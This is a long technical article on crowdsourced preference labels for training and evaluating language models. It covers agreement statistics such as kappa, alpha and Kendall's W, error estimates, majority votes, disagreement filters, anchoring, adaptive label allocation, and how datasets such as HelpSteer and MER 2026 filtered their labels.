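# Label reliability versus dataset size in crowdsourced preference data

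## How preference labels are collected, and how their reliability is measured

Preference data record which of two or more AI outputs a person preferred. Developers use them to train language models, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce the kind of answer that people chose. They also use them to test which of two finished models people prefer. Most of the judgements come from paid annotators, many of them crowdworkers on online platforms. Annotators often disagree on a quarter or more of two-way choices, and every judgement costs money. Dataset builders therefore have to decide how much to spend on labelling new comparisons and how much on having more people label the same ones.

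### From prompt to label

An item is a prompt with two or more responses. An annotator reads the item and either picks the best response or ranks them all. The recorded judgement is a label.

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern for much that followed. The team hired about 40 contractors and took most of its prompts from customers who had typed them into a trial interface. For each prompt a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking is a quick way to gather comparisons, since an ordering of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 36 pairs for nine responses. But 36 pairs from one person's single ranking are not worth 36 separate judgements. When the team shuffled the pairs into the training data as if they were separate, the model overfitted after one pass, and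 the fix was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together. (This is worth remembering whenever a dataset's advertised size is a count of pairs.)

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic collected preference labels in live chat. Crowdworkers wrote a message, saw two candidate responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In a parallel exercise, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. They could also record how strong their preference was. Anthropic dropped the comparisons at the weakest level and weighted the rest equally.

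### What the labels are for

The usual next step is to train a reward model, which learns from the labels to score responses as people would. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between pairs, connects scores to choices. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

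Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means about 73% of choices go to A, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. The training loss is steepest where a label contradicts the current scores, so a single wrong label moves a partly trained reward model further than a right one does.

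Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method, adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

The same kind of label can also test models. Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and converted the win rates into Elo scores, as used in chess. Elo is Bradley-Terry on a different scale, with a 100-point lead corresponding to winning about 64% of comparisons. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers compared graphic designs from four image generators two at a time, making six comparisons for each prompt. A Bradley-Terry fit then turned each designer's six choices into a ranking of the four.

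### The label budget

Whatever the labels are for, there is a limit to how many a project can buy. If N is the number of items and k the number of labels on each, the label budget is

$$B = N \times k$$

With B fixed, increasing k reduces N. A larger k can improve label reliability, the chance that a careful repeat of the judgement would give the recorded label. But a smaller N can reduce coverage, the range of prompts, difficulties, languages and people's views that the finished dataset represents.

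More items do not guarantee coverage, though. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used three models to generate scenarios in which an AI agent might leak private information, and all three produced too many scenarios about health and medicine. The team therefore capped each domain at 25% of the pool. For a similar reason, the InstructGPT team took at most 200 prompts from each customer.

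The number of labels per item, k, can also vary. Tamber and colleagues collected at least two labels for each training item and three for each test item, and added more when annotators had no clear majority.

### Measures of agreement

Preference questions have no answer key, so projects estimate reliability from how often annotators agree. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same label. Some of those matches happen by chance, and how many depends on the task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI experiment, the researchers compared four responses at a time and agreed with each other about 60% of the time. Chance agreement is 25% with four options, so 60% is well above it, but it would be only slightly above the 50% expected with two options. The researchers still considered their agreement rate low.

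Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. Annotators for *PrivacyAlign* chose which of two messages they preferred and marked whether each message left out something relevant. Raw agreement was similar for both questions, at 78.1% on preferences and 75.8% on omissions, but kappa was 0.606 for preferences and only 0.120 for omissions. Kappa was low for omissions because annotators marked only 16.5% of messages as leaving something out. Two people who each mark 16.5% of messages at random will agree on 0.165² + 0.835² of them, or about 72%, so the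 observed 75.8% is only slightly better than chance. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use what it remembers of a user's preferences, is an extreme case. Its annotators agreed on 97.75% of items, but chance alone would produce 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. Because the material contained almost no exceptions, the check could not show whether the two annotators would have agreed about them, and the low kappa is not evidence that they were careless.

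In an ordinary two-way preference, the better response is about as likely to be on the left as on the right, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is about one half, and kappa is about twice the observed agreement minus one. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Pairwise agreement was 71.4%, and Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two annotators, was 0.428, which equals 2 × 0.714 − 1. Kappa ranged from 0.348 on the arts to 0.503 on law and regulation, although all the experts came from the same pool of 16.

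Krippendorff's alpha is more general. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, can be computed when some annotators skipped items, and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. That weighting suits graded labels. The *TASTE* designers, for example, labeled invented content in images as none, minor or major, and a split between none and minor should count less than a split between none and major. By convention, social scientists rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8. Preference data rarely come near these levels, and the designers' rankings reached about 0.19. Zhu and colleagues could still reject the hypothesis of random ranking on all nine of their criteria, so annotators can have a real but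 weak shared preference even when alpha is low.

Kendall's W is for full rankings. If m annotators each rank n responses, add up the ranks that each response received and let S be the sum of squared deviations of those totals from their mean. Then

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

W is 1 when all annotators rank the items in the same order and 0 when every item has the same rank total. Unlike kappa and alpha, it does not correct for chance agreement. If m annotators rank at random, W averages 1/m, so a W of about 0.5 from two annotators is not evidence that they agree.

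### From agreement to error

An agreement rate is not an error rate, but under some assumptions one gives the other. Suppose that each two-way choice has a correct answer and that two annotators miss it independently, each with probability e. They agree when both are right, with probability (1 − e)², or both wrong, with probability e². So

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e), \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

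Agreement of 73% implies an error rate e of about 0.16, and 63% implies about 0.25. The error rate is well below the disagreement rate because an error by either annotator alone makes the two disagree.

The table applies the formula to several projects, including two not yet discussed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's annotators compared summaries. *AttuneBench* (2026) tests emotional intelligence in conversation and is at the low end of the range.

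| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied e |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | annotators with each other | 72% | 0.17 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | annotators who made the training data | 72.6% | 0.16 |
| same | separate annotators, hired as a check | 77.3% | 0.13 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | crowdworkers with Anthropic researchers | about 63% | 0.25 |
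| Lv and colleagues | experts with each other | 71.4% | 0.17 |
| *AttuneBench* | three raters with each other | 57.6% | 0.31 |

In 2026, experts with master's degrees agreed about as often as OpenAI's contractors had in 2020. The tasks differ too much to establish a trend, but hiring better-qualified people evidently does not eliminate disagreement. In the InstructGPT project, annotators who had passed a screening test agreed less often than those who had not taken it.

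Anthropic's figure compares crowdworkers with researchers, so the 25% error rate is right only if both groups err equally often. If the researchers erred 16% of the time, the crowdworkers' rate would have to be about 31%.

The formula also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently and that items are equally difficult. When either assumption fails, the labels tend to look more reliable than they are. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred responses with web links that did not work, and two annotators who make this mistake on the same item still agree. Difficulty also varies. In the summarisation project, annotators agreed with researchers about 65% to 85% of the time, depending on the comparison and the annotator. If half the items in a dataset are obvious and annotators choose at random on the other half, agreement is 75%. The formula then gives an e of 0.15, but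 the true average is 0.25.

The largest assumption is that a correct answer exists. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe disagreement as mainly random error when annotators understand the question in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that records those views accurately. A choice between a clearly better and a clearly worse response plausibly meets these conditions. In other cases, some disagreement arises because people want different things, and the formula cannot distinguish this from error. An e of 0.16 is equally consistent with annotators who make mistakes 16% of the time and with a population in which 16% sincerely prefer the other response.

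Asking the same person again helps to distinguish a sincere minority taste from a slip, since people should repeat an answer they meant but usually won't repeat a slip. Few projects measure this consistency, called test-retest agreement, and it can be very low. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

The summarisation data allow a rough check of how much disagreement comes from independent errors. If annotators and researchers each err independently about 17% of the time, replacing one annotator's label with the majority label of three should raise agreement with the researchers from 72% to about 78%. If instead all disagreement came from items on which people choose at random, the majority label would agree with the researchers no more often than a single label. The observed figure was 77%, so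 on that task, at least, most of the disagreement behaved like independent error. The researchers also agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, against 65% to 80% otherwise. This also suggests that much of the disagreement was error, though some of the higher agreement may come from colleagues deferring to each other.

### One label, several, or several and a filter

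The summarisation team knew that repeated labels can improve reliability, but still usually collected one label per comparison "in order to maximize label throughput". Anthropic similarly chose diverse data over a smaller set with more checking. Lv and colleagues instead collected about 17,000 judgements on 5,651 pairs, an average of about three per pair.

With a budget of 12,000 judgements, a project can collect one label on each of 12,000 items, three labels on each of 4,000 items with a vote to settle each one, or two labels on each of 6,000 items followed by a disagreement filter, which discards items whose labels differ by more than a set amount. If annotators agree 73% of the time, roughly 1,900 of the labels in the first option will be wrong, provided the formula holds. In the third option, if the task is a two-way choice, the filter discards every item with differing labels, so the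 retention rate is 73% and 4,380 items remain. The 1,620 discarded items are not a random sample of the 6,000, because they are the ones on which annotators disagreed.

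## What a second annotation round and a disagreement filter do to the labels

In blind relabelling, a second annotator judges the same item without seeing the first label. If the two labels match, the project keeps the item. If they differ, it can discard the item or pay a third annotator to break the tie. Some projects instead show the second annotator the first label and ask for changes, but a match is then much weaker evidence that the label is reliable.

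### Four ways to spend 10,000 labels

Suppose a project can pay for 10,000 labels, each a choice between two responses. Every item is equally hard, and annotators independently pick the wrong response with probability e = 0.2. The figures calculated from these assumptions, here and below, are illustrations, not measurements. With one label per item, the dataset has 10,000 items and 80% of its labels are correct.

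With three labels per item, the majority label is correct if all three annotators are right or exactly two are:

$$(1-e)^3 + 3(1-e)^2e = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

Accuracy rises to 89.6%, but the budget now covers only 3,333 items.

The first two annotators agree 68% of the time, and when they do, a third label cannot change the outcome. A project that buys a third label only when the first two differ pays for 2 + 2e(1 − e) = 2.32 labels per item on average, and gets the same 89.6% accuracy on about 4,310 items. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes the same rule in European breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram and a third arbitrates if they disagree.

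The remaining option is the disagreement filter, with two labels per item. Its retention rate R is the agreement rate from the previous section, and the wrong labels that remain are those on which both annotators erred:

$$R = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{remaining error} = \frac{e^2}{(1-e)^2 + e^2}$$

If two annotators independently choose between two responses, each with an error rate of e = 0.2, both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%. A filter that drops disagreements therefore keeps a share R = 0.68 of the items. Of 5,000 items, about 3,400 remain, and 5.9% of their labels (0.04/0.68) are wrong.

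| Procedure | Labels per item started | Items in the dataset | Accuracy | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Three labels, majority | 3 | 3,333 | 89.6% | 2,986 | 347 |
| Third label only on disagreement | 2.32 | 4,310 | 89.6% | 3,862 | 448 |
| Two labels, disagreements discarded | 2 | 3,400 | 94.1% | 3,200 | 200 |

All three kinds of relabelling yield less than half as many correct labels as single labelling would have. This arithmetic cannot show whether a model learns more from 8,000 correct labels mixed with 2,000 wrong ones or from 3,200 correct labels mixed with 200 wrong ones.

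A single label has 4 to 1 odds of being right. Requiring two matching labels raises the odds to 16 to 1. Requiring three raises them to 64 to 1, or 98.5%, but only 52% of items would pass. *HPSv3* (2025), an image-preference project, went further by using 9 to 19 annotators for each pair in its main dataset and training on the pairs with annotator confidence above 95%.

The filter produces more accurate labels than the tie-break, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the tie-break stops at a two-to-one vote. One vote each way cancels out, which leaves a split item exactly as uncertain as an unlabelled one. If the project keeps labelling split items until one response leads by two votes, every item finishes with the same 16-to-1 odds that the filter gives. This takes an average of 2/0.68 = 2.94 labels per item, so 10,000 labels cover 3,400 items at 94.1% accuracy, exactly as with the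 filter. If all items are equally hard, then, discarding split items has no advantage over continuing to label them, and it uses up 5,000 items to end with 3,400. A good argument for the filter has to start from the fact that some items are harder than others and may not be worth the extra labels.

A filter's strictness also depends on what the annotators record. On a two-way choice, two people who guess agree half the time, so half of their items pass. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so two people who rank them at random produce the same order only one time in 24. Requiring identical orders would also discard many careful rankings, so a project might accept rankings that differ by one swap of neighbouring responses. Four of the 24 orders then pass, and random rankings pass one time in six.

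### How much a vote can add

Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, gave the general formula for a vote. If 2N + 1 annotators are each correct with probability p, independently, the majority label is correct with probability

$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \binom{2N+1}{i}\, p^{2N+1-i}(1-p)^i$$

where i counts the wrong votes. Going from one label to three adds 4.8 percentage points when p is 0.6, 8.4 points when it is 0.7, 9.6 points at 0.8 and 7.2 points at 0.9. The gain peaks at p ≈ 0.79, so the example above is close to the best case for a three-way vote. Very good annotators leave little to correct, and very poor ones outvote each other too often.

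Further labels add less. At p = 0.8, the fourth and fifth labels together add another 4.6 points. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured a similar decline on real labels by testing how well a few votes predicted the rest of the panel's in three collections of conversations annotated for emotion. In one collection, the first additional vote cut the prediction loss by 0.583 nats (a unit of information) and the second by 0.221. In another, the cuts were 0.180 and 0.069.

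A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best annotator alone. Ipeirotis and colleagues considered three annotators with accuracies p − d, p and p + d. If the middle one is right 80% of the time, their formula shows that the vote is more accurate only while the best annotator is below about 90%. Above that, the project gets more accurate labels by giving all the items to the best annotator, if it can tell who that is.

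The cost of preparing each item also affects how labels and items trade off within a budget. If preparing an item costs as much as three labels, an item with one label costs four units and an item with five labels costs eight, so five times the labels cost only twice the money. This matters when experts write the prompts or when each response is a long research report, but much less when a model produces the responses at little cost. When a filter discards an item, the money spent preparing it is lost along with the money spent on its labels.

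### Easy and hard items

Suppose half the items are easy, with e = 0.05, and half are hard, with e = 0.4. Two annotators will agree on 90.5% of the easy items but only 52% of the hard ones. Of 5,000 items, about 3,560 pass the filter, and the hard share falls from 50% to about 36%. Among the items that pass, label accuracy rises from 95% to 99.7% for easy items, but only from 60% to 69% (0.36/0.52) for hard ones, because two annotators who are nearly guessing often agree on the wrong label.

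Overall accuracy rises from 77.5% with single labels to 88.6% after filtering, but about 4 of those 11 points come from having a smaller share of hard items. If the filter had kept easy and hard items in equal numbers, accuracy would be 84.5%. A project that needs its model to handle hard comparisons should not count those 4 points as a gain.

The project is also likely to overestimate how many of the filtered labels are correct. Agreement would be 71%, which under the equal-difficulty formula implies that the error rate is 17% and that 95.7% of the filtered labels are correct. The actual figure is seven points lower.

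Tie-breaking labels are also less accurate. About 83% of the split items are hard, so the third label is right only 66% of the time, compared with 77.5% for a first label on a new item. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), a paper on how people perceive classifiers' mistakes, reports consistent earlier findings that the ratio of disagreement usually stays about constant even with many annotations on one item. Extra labels settle a 60–40 split only slowly, and they never settle an even one.

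In this case, discarding items on which annotators disagree can work better than collecting more labels for them. Labelling every item until one response leads by two votes would now take about 3.03 labels per item and yield about 3,300 items, 84.5% of them correctly labelled. The filter yields more items and a higher share of correct labels. But labelling to a two-vote lead keeps about 1,650 hard items, compared with 1,300 under the filter, and leaves more of them correctly labelled (about 1,140, against 900).

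### Errors that annotators share

Relabelling removes only errors that a second annotator is unlikely to repeat. Suppose again that each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, but that half of this error comes from a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers. On 10% of the items, the worse response is longer and every annotator chooses it. On the other 90%, annotators err independently with probability 1/9, for a total error rate of 20%.

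The share of items that pass the filter with correct labels is 0.9 × (8/9)² = 0.711, and the share that pass with wrong labels is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.111. Accuracy after filtering is therefore 0.711/0.822, or about 86.5%, compared with 94.1% if the errors were independent.

The filter discards none of the biased items, because annotators all agree on them. Their share of the dataset grows from 10% to 12%, and they account for 90% of the wrong labels that remain. These errors may harm a reward model more than scattered errors would, because they all favour length and form a pattern, while scattered errors partly cancel out over many items. The filter has also removed much of the noise around that pattern.

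The agreement rate doesn't help detect the problem either. It is 82%, higher than the 68% that independent errors produce, so the formula from the previous section would put the error rate at about 10%, half its true value.

In this case, the tie-break does better than the filter. Collecting a third label where the first two differ takes about 2.18 labels per item and covers roughly 4,590 items, with 86.9% labeled correctly. The filter keeps about 4,110 items, with 86.5% labeled correctly. More votes would raise accuracy further, but never above 90%.

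A bias that affects only some annotators can still make the labels worse. If 60% of annotators wrongly prefer the longer answer on some item, a single label is right with probability 0.4, and the majority of three is right with probability only 0.352. As Ipeirotis and colleagues note, once an annotator's probability of being right falls below one half, each increase in the size of the panel makes the label worse. The remedies are different instructions or different annotators. Shuffling the order of the responses helps with one bias, a preference for whichever response comes first, because two annotators with that bias will disagree if they see different orders.

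### A second annotator who sees the first ranking

Everything so far assumes that the second annotator works blind. In second-round re-ranking, a project may instead show the annotator the existing ranking and ask for corrections. The reviewer can then catch slips that the first annotator would readily admit, such as a misread prompt. But showing the ranking also risks anchoring, where the reviewer's judgement drifts towards the ranking they have already seen.

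Annotators can drift a long way toward labels they are shown. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers mark the themes in 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination, with five people on each excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested. Majorities of the unaided workers chose 40% of the suggested themes, while majorities of those who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on the display. Requiring all five annotators to agree did not remove the effect. All five chose 8% of the suggestions when they worked unaided and 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 occurrences to 19.

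Workers who saw suggestions did not save time, though they also had an extra question to answer. They failed comprehension checks no more often than the unaided group, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation, and screening out careless workers would probably not have solved the problem.

In that experiment, the anchor came from a machine and the task had many defensible answers. Cancer screening provides evidence on how people respond to another person's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the mammograms of 1.12 million women in England. Some second readers could see the first reader's decision and others could not. At first screens, when the first reader had recalled a woman for further tests, the second reader did the same 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader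 had not recalled the woman, visibility made no difference. A third reader normally gave an opinion only when the first two disagreed, so some doubtful recalls did not go to arbitration. The study was observational, and first readers also recalled fewer women where second readers were blinded, so differences between screening centres may explain part of the wider pattern.

The five-point effect is modest compared with the shift among the crowdworkers. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that in one domain, annotators with suggestions agreed with each other more than annotators without them did. But annotators with suggestions agreed with those without as often as the latter agreed among themselves, so the suggestions had not pulled the two groups apart. Preference judgements are probably more easily swayed by suggestions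 than either of these expert tasks, because crowdworkers often make them and two responses are often close enough that either order looks reasonable.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested whether the anchored labels were worse. Five trained students analysed the grammar of sentences by English learners. For each of 360 sentences, one student reviewed another student's analysis, and two more reviewed the output of two different parsing programs. The reviewers did not know where the analysis came from. Where the reviewed versions differed, a fifth student preferred the one that had started from a person's analysis 57% to 64% of the time, depending on the program and the type of label. Where a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one program had produced, the fifth student preferred the human version 74% to 85% of the time.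 The reviewers had approved errors that they would probably not have made themselves.

The same experiments show a way to review annotations while keeping them independent. On 300 newspaper sentences, two students each wrote an analysis from scratch, and two other students each reviewed one of the two analyses. Agreement between the analyses rose from 88.3% of words to 90.3% after review. Neither reviewer had seen both analyses, so Berzak and colleagues could attribute the increase to corrected errors.

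Take e = 0.2 and equally hard items again, but suppose that anchoring leads the second annotator to accept the first label half the time and judge independently otherwise. The two labels now match on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 84% of items, so the filter keeps 4,200 of 5,000, but only 85.7% of the kept labels are correct. If the project treats the 84% as agreement between independent annotators, the formula gives an expected accuracy of 99.1%. The project has paid for 10,000 labels and has a smaller dataset than single labelling would have given, with accuracy less than six points higher.

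If the second label replaces the first, even that improvement may disappear. The replacement is also one person's judgement, and it is right 80% of the time unless reading the earlier ranking helps the annotator judge better. A project can get most of the benefit of both designs by collecting the two labels blind and then showing them to the annotators. *Cheems* (2025) used this approach to build a benchmark for Chinese reward models. Two annotators worked double-blind, discussed their discrepancies and passed unresolved cases to other teams. Reliability should be measured using the labels from before the discussion.

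### Sending the next label where it should help most

Buying a third label only when the first two disagree is a simple case of adaptive allocation, in which the labels collected so far determine which item gets the next one. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (Chen, Lin and Zhou, 2014) develops a method for this called the optimistic knowledge gradient.

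For each item, the method keeps a probability distribution over the share of the crowd that would choose response A. Before any labels arrive, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After a votes for A and b votes for B, the distribution is Beta(a + 1, b + 1), which narrows as votes accumulate. The method then computes the probability that the leading response is the one most of the crowd would choose. It calculates how one more vote for A or for B would change that probability, and uses the better of the two results (hence "optimistic"). The item with the largest gain gets the next label, and the calculation repeats.

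These are the values for the simplest cases:

| Votes so far | Confidence now | Confidence after the more helpful vote | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| One for each response | 50% | 68.75% | 18.75 points |
| One | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| Two for the same response | 87.5% | 93.75% | 6.25 points |

The method first gives every item one label. It then starts on second labels, and whenever two labels conflict, it buys a third before moving on. This tie-break rule follows from the method and doesn't have to be specified separately. The method uses an optimistic estimate of the gain from one more label because the expected gain, averaged over both possible votes, is exactly zero unless the item is tied. A single vote can produce a tie but cannot reverse a lead. A policy based on the average would therefore give no reason to recheck an item with one vote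 or two matching votes.

In a simulation with 21 items of varying difficulty and an average of five labels per item, the method assigned fewer labels to the most evenly divided items than to moderately divided ones. The most divided item received the most labels only when the average was 50 per item, so a small budget is better spent on moderately divided items.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on real labels for 800 sentence pairs. For each pair, ten workers had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. A version that also estimated each worker's reliability reached 92.05% accuracy with 40% of the labels, an average of four per item. That task has an answer key, whereas with preferences the method can only identify what the majority would choose. With a large budget, it will collect the most labels on items where the majority is narrow.

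A more obvious approach, sending the next label wherever the existing votes are most mixed, worked worse in the long run than giving every item the same number of labels. Ipeirotis and colleagues report this under the heading "What Not To Do". If annotators are right 60% of the time, an item with 600 votes against 400 is settled beyond reasonable doubt, but it keeps getting more labels because its votes are still very mixed. An item with three matching wrong votes never gets another label because its votes show no disagreement.

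The method that worked combined a proper estimate of the uncertainty in each item's votes with the uncertainty of models trained on the noisy labels. Models tend to be uncertain near mislabelled items, which makes those items easier to find. Across eight datasets with simulated annotators, this method raised the classifiers' average score from 0.770 under equal allocation to 0.825, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

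Another family of rules stops labelling an item once the answer is sufficiently certain. Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya (2024), in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget*, estimate each annotator's accuracy on items with known answers, then weight the votes accordingly and stop when the answer reaches a chosen confidence or after five labels. In their simulation with annotators who were right 80% to 100% of the time, 15,000 labels covered 4,517 items with an error rate of 0.83%. With five labels for every item, the same number of labels covered 3,000 items with an error rate of 0.86%.

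Most of that saving is possible without the weighting. A majority vote of five is decided once three annotators agree. If annotators are right 90% of the time, stopping there takes 3.3 labels per item on average, so 15,000 labels cover about 4,520 items with the same 0.86% error. The weighting was more useful when annotators' accuracy ranged from 60% to 90%, where it lowered the error from 10.4% to 9.3% and still covered 3,690 items.

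With comparisons, a project can also save labels by using some results to predict others. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, few labels are needed on A against C. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) builds this into an adaptive method, using the Bradley-Terry model and an estimate of each worker's reliability. In simulations, some closely matched pairs got ten times as many labels as distant ones. On 7,898 real comparisons of the reading difficulty of 491 paragraphs, the method ranked the paragraphs more accurately than random selection did, with the clearest advantage at low budgets. The method suits ranking a few models. It suits training data less well because each prompt usually has its own responses, so comparing a close pair on one prompt provides little information about the next.

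Adaptive rules also collect more labels for some kinds of items than for others, which can distort any average taken over the dataset. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) addresses this by selecting comparisons at random. Its policy predicts how people would vote, using past preference data or an AI judge, then sets the probability of asking a person based on that prediction, the cost of each comparison and the budget. Every type of comparison has at least a minimum probability of being labelled, so an analyst can later give more weight to the types that people rarely labelled. Reweighting can't correct for the items a disagreement filter removes, because an item has no chance of staying in the dataset once its two labels differ.

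## How published preference datasets have relabelled and discarded

Published datasets that filter by disagreement retain about 38% to 90% of their data. Much of that range comes from differences between the filters, so a low retention rate does not by itself mean that the annotators were unreliable.

### Unanimity among three annotators

*MER 2026* (Lian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition of the same name on recognising emotions. In its preference track, a model is given a video and two written descriptions of a person's emotional state, and predicts which description people prefer. For the test set, the organisers hired five annotators who had passed a qualification test and randomly assigned three of them to each of 1,000 samples. Annotators could choose either description or call a tie. The organisers kept the 380 samples on which all three annotators agreed, then dropped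 the only one labelled a tie. They therefore collected 3,000 labels to get 379 test items, or nearly eight labels for each item kept.

The two training sets are different. One has 2,096 items with a single label each. The other has 574 items that the organisers describe as majority-labelled, and it comes from an earlier project. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *EmoPrefer*, had three master's students judge descriptions of 1,368 videos. Their text says that they kept only unanimous items, but a figure caption mentions majority votes. The numbers favour unanimity. If all three annotators agree on a share u of items and give three different answers on a share d, then two annotators agree with each other at a rate of

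$$A = u + \frac{1 - u - d}{3}$$

The observed rate was 59.2%, with ties counted as a third answer. The labels were unanimous for 574 of 1,368 videos (42%), which is consistent with that rate if d is about 6%. At that value of d, a majority vote would have kept about 1,280 videos.

By the same formula, two annotators on the MER 2026 test set agreed at most 58.7% of the time. The accuracy of the 380 unanimous labels depends on how difficulty varies between items. If all items were equally hard and errors were independent, about 93% of the labels would be correct. If some items were obvious and annotators guessed between the two descriptions on the rest, only about 73% would be correct, because three people who guess still agree a quarter of the time. In that case, even a perfect model should match only about 73% of the labels, but the best model the organisers tested matched 78.9%. The labels'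 true accuracy is therefore probably between 73% and 93%.

Unanimity also removes nearly every tie. Some pairs of descriptions really are equally good, but three people rarely all say so.

### Spread limits and outliers

Graded labels allow a filter to tolerate small disagreements. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, at least three annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. If their ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth of responses needed the extra two.

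The team then kept the three ratings closest to each other. If these still differed by more than 2 points for either response to a prompt, it dropped both responses. This step removed about 10% of the samples and left 10,681 prompts with two responses each. The team chose 2 points as a compromise, since annotators sometimes differ because of taste and not because they misread the task. Over all stages, including the removal of annotators it considered untrustworthy, the team discarded about half of the individual annotations.

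Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, added direct comparisons of the same responses. Three to five annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. The team again kept the three closest labels and dropped the 10% of pairs where these differed by more than 2. It then averaged the three labels, rounded the result, and dropped another 22% of the pairs, whose rounded average was 0. This left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original set.

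Together, these two rules ensure that the three closest labels for every pair left for training favour the same response, apart from the few pairs with fewer than three usable labels. The scale has no 0, so three labels within 2 points of each other either all favour the same response or are a mixture of −1 and 1. A mixture averages to −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to 0, so the pair is discarded.

The retention rate is so much higher than in MER 2026 at least partly because outliers are removed before the 2-point limit is applied. Labels of 3, 3, 2, −3 and −3 become 3, 3 and 2, so a three-to-two split enters the dataset as a confident preference. Adding annotators therefore makes the filter more lenient. If annotators chose at random among the six options, the limit would pass 28% of pairs with three labels, 67% with four, and every pair with five, because five labels always include three on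 the same side.

The same selection inflates the agreement statistics. The HelpSteer projects use quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. For the comparisons, kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels, 0.843 after the team removed outliers and wide spreads, and 0.878 after it also removed the zeros. Wang and colleagues take the rise to 0.843 as evidence that removing outliers works, but after the same filtering, random clicking would score about 0.83 on the surviving pairs with three labels each and just under 0.9 on those with five. The raw 0.489 is therefore the figure to compare with other projects.

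Kappa for the helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706, then to 0.791 after the final filter. The first increase came after the team clarified its guidelines, added human reviews, removed low-agreement annotators and kept only the ratings closest to each other, so the contribution of each step is unknown.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 40,476 pairs, with specialist annotators for science, code and 13 languages other than English. Annotators could answer that neither response was valid. The earlier project had ignored such answers and kept the other labels, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* removed a pair if even one annotator gave that answer. If each annotator gave it 5% of the time, independently, the rule would remove 14% of pairs with three annotators and 23% with five. Prompts on which both models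 fail are likely to be among the harder ones, so the rule probably reduces coverage of hard prompts.

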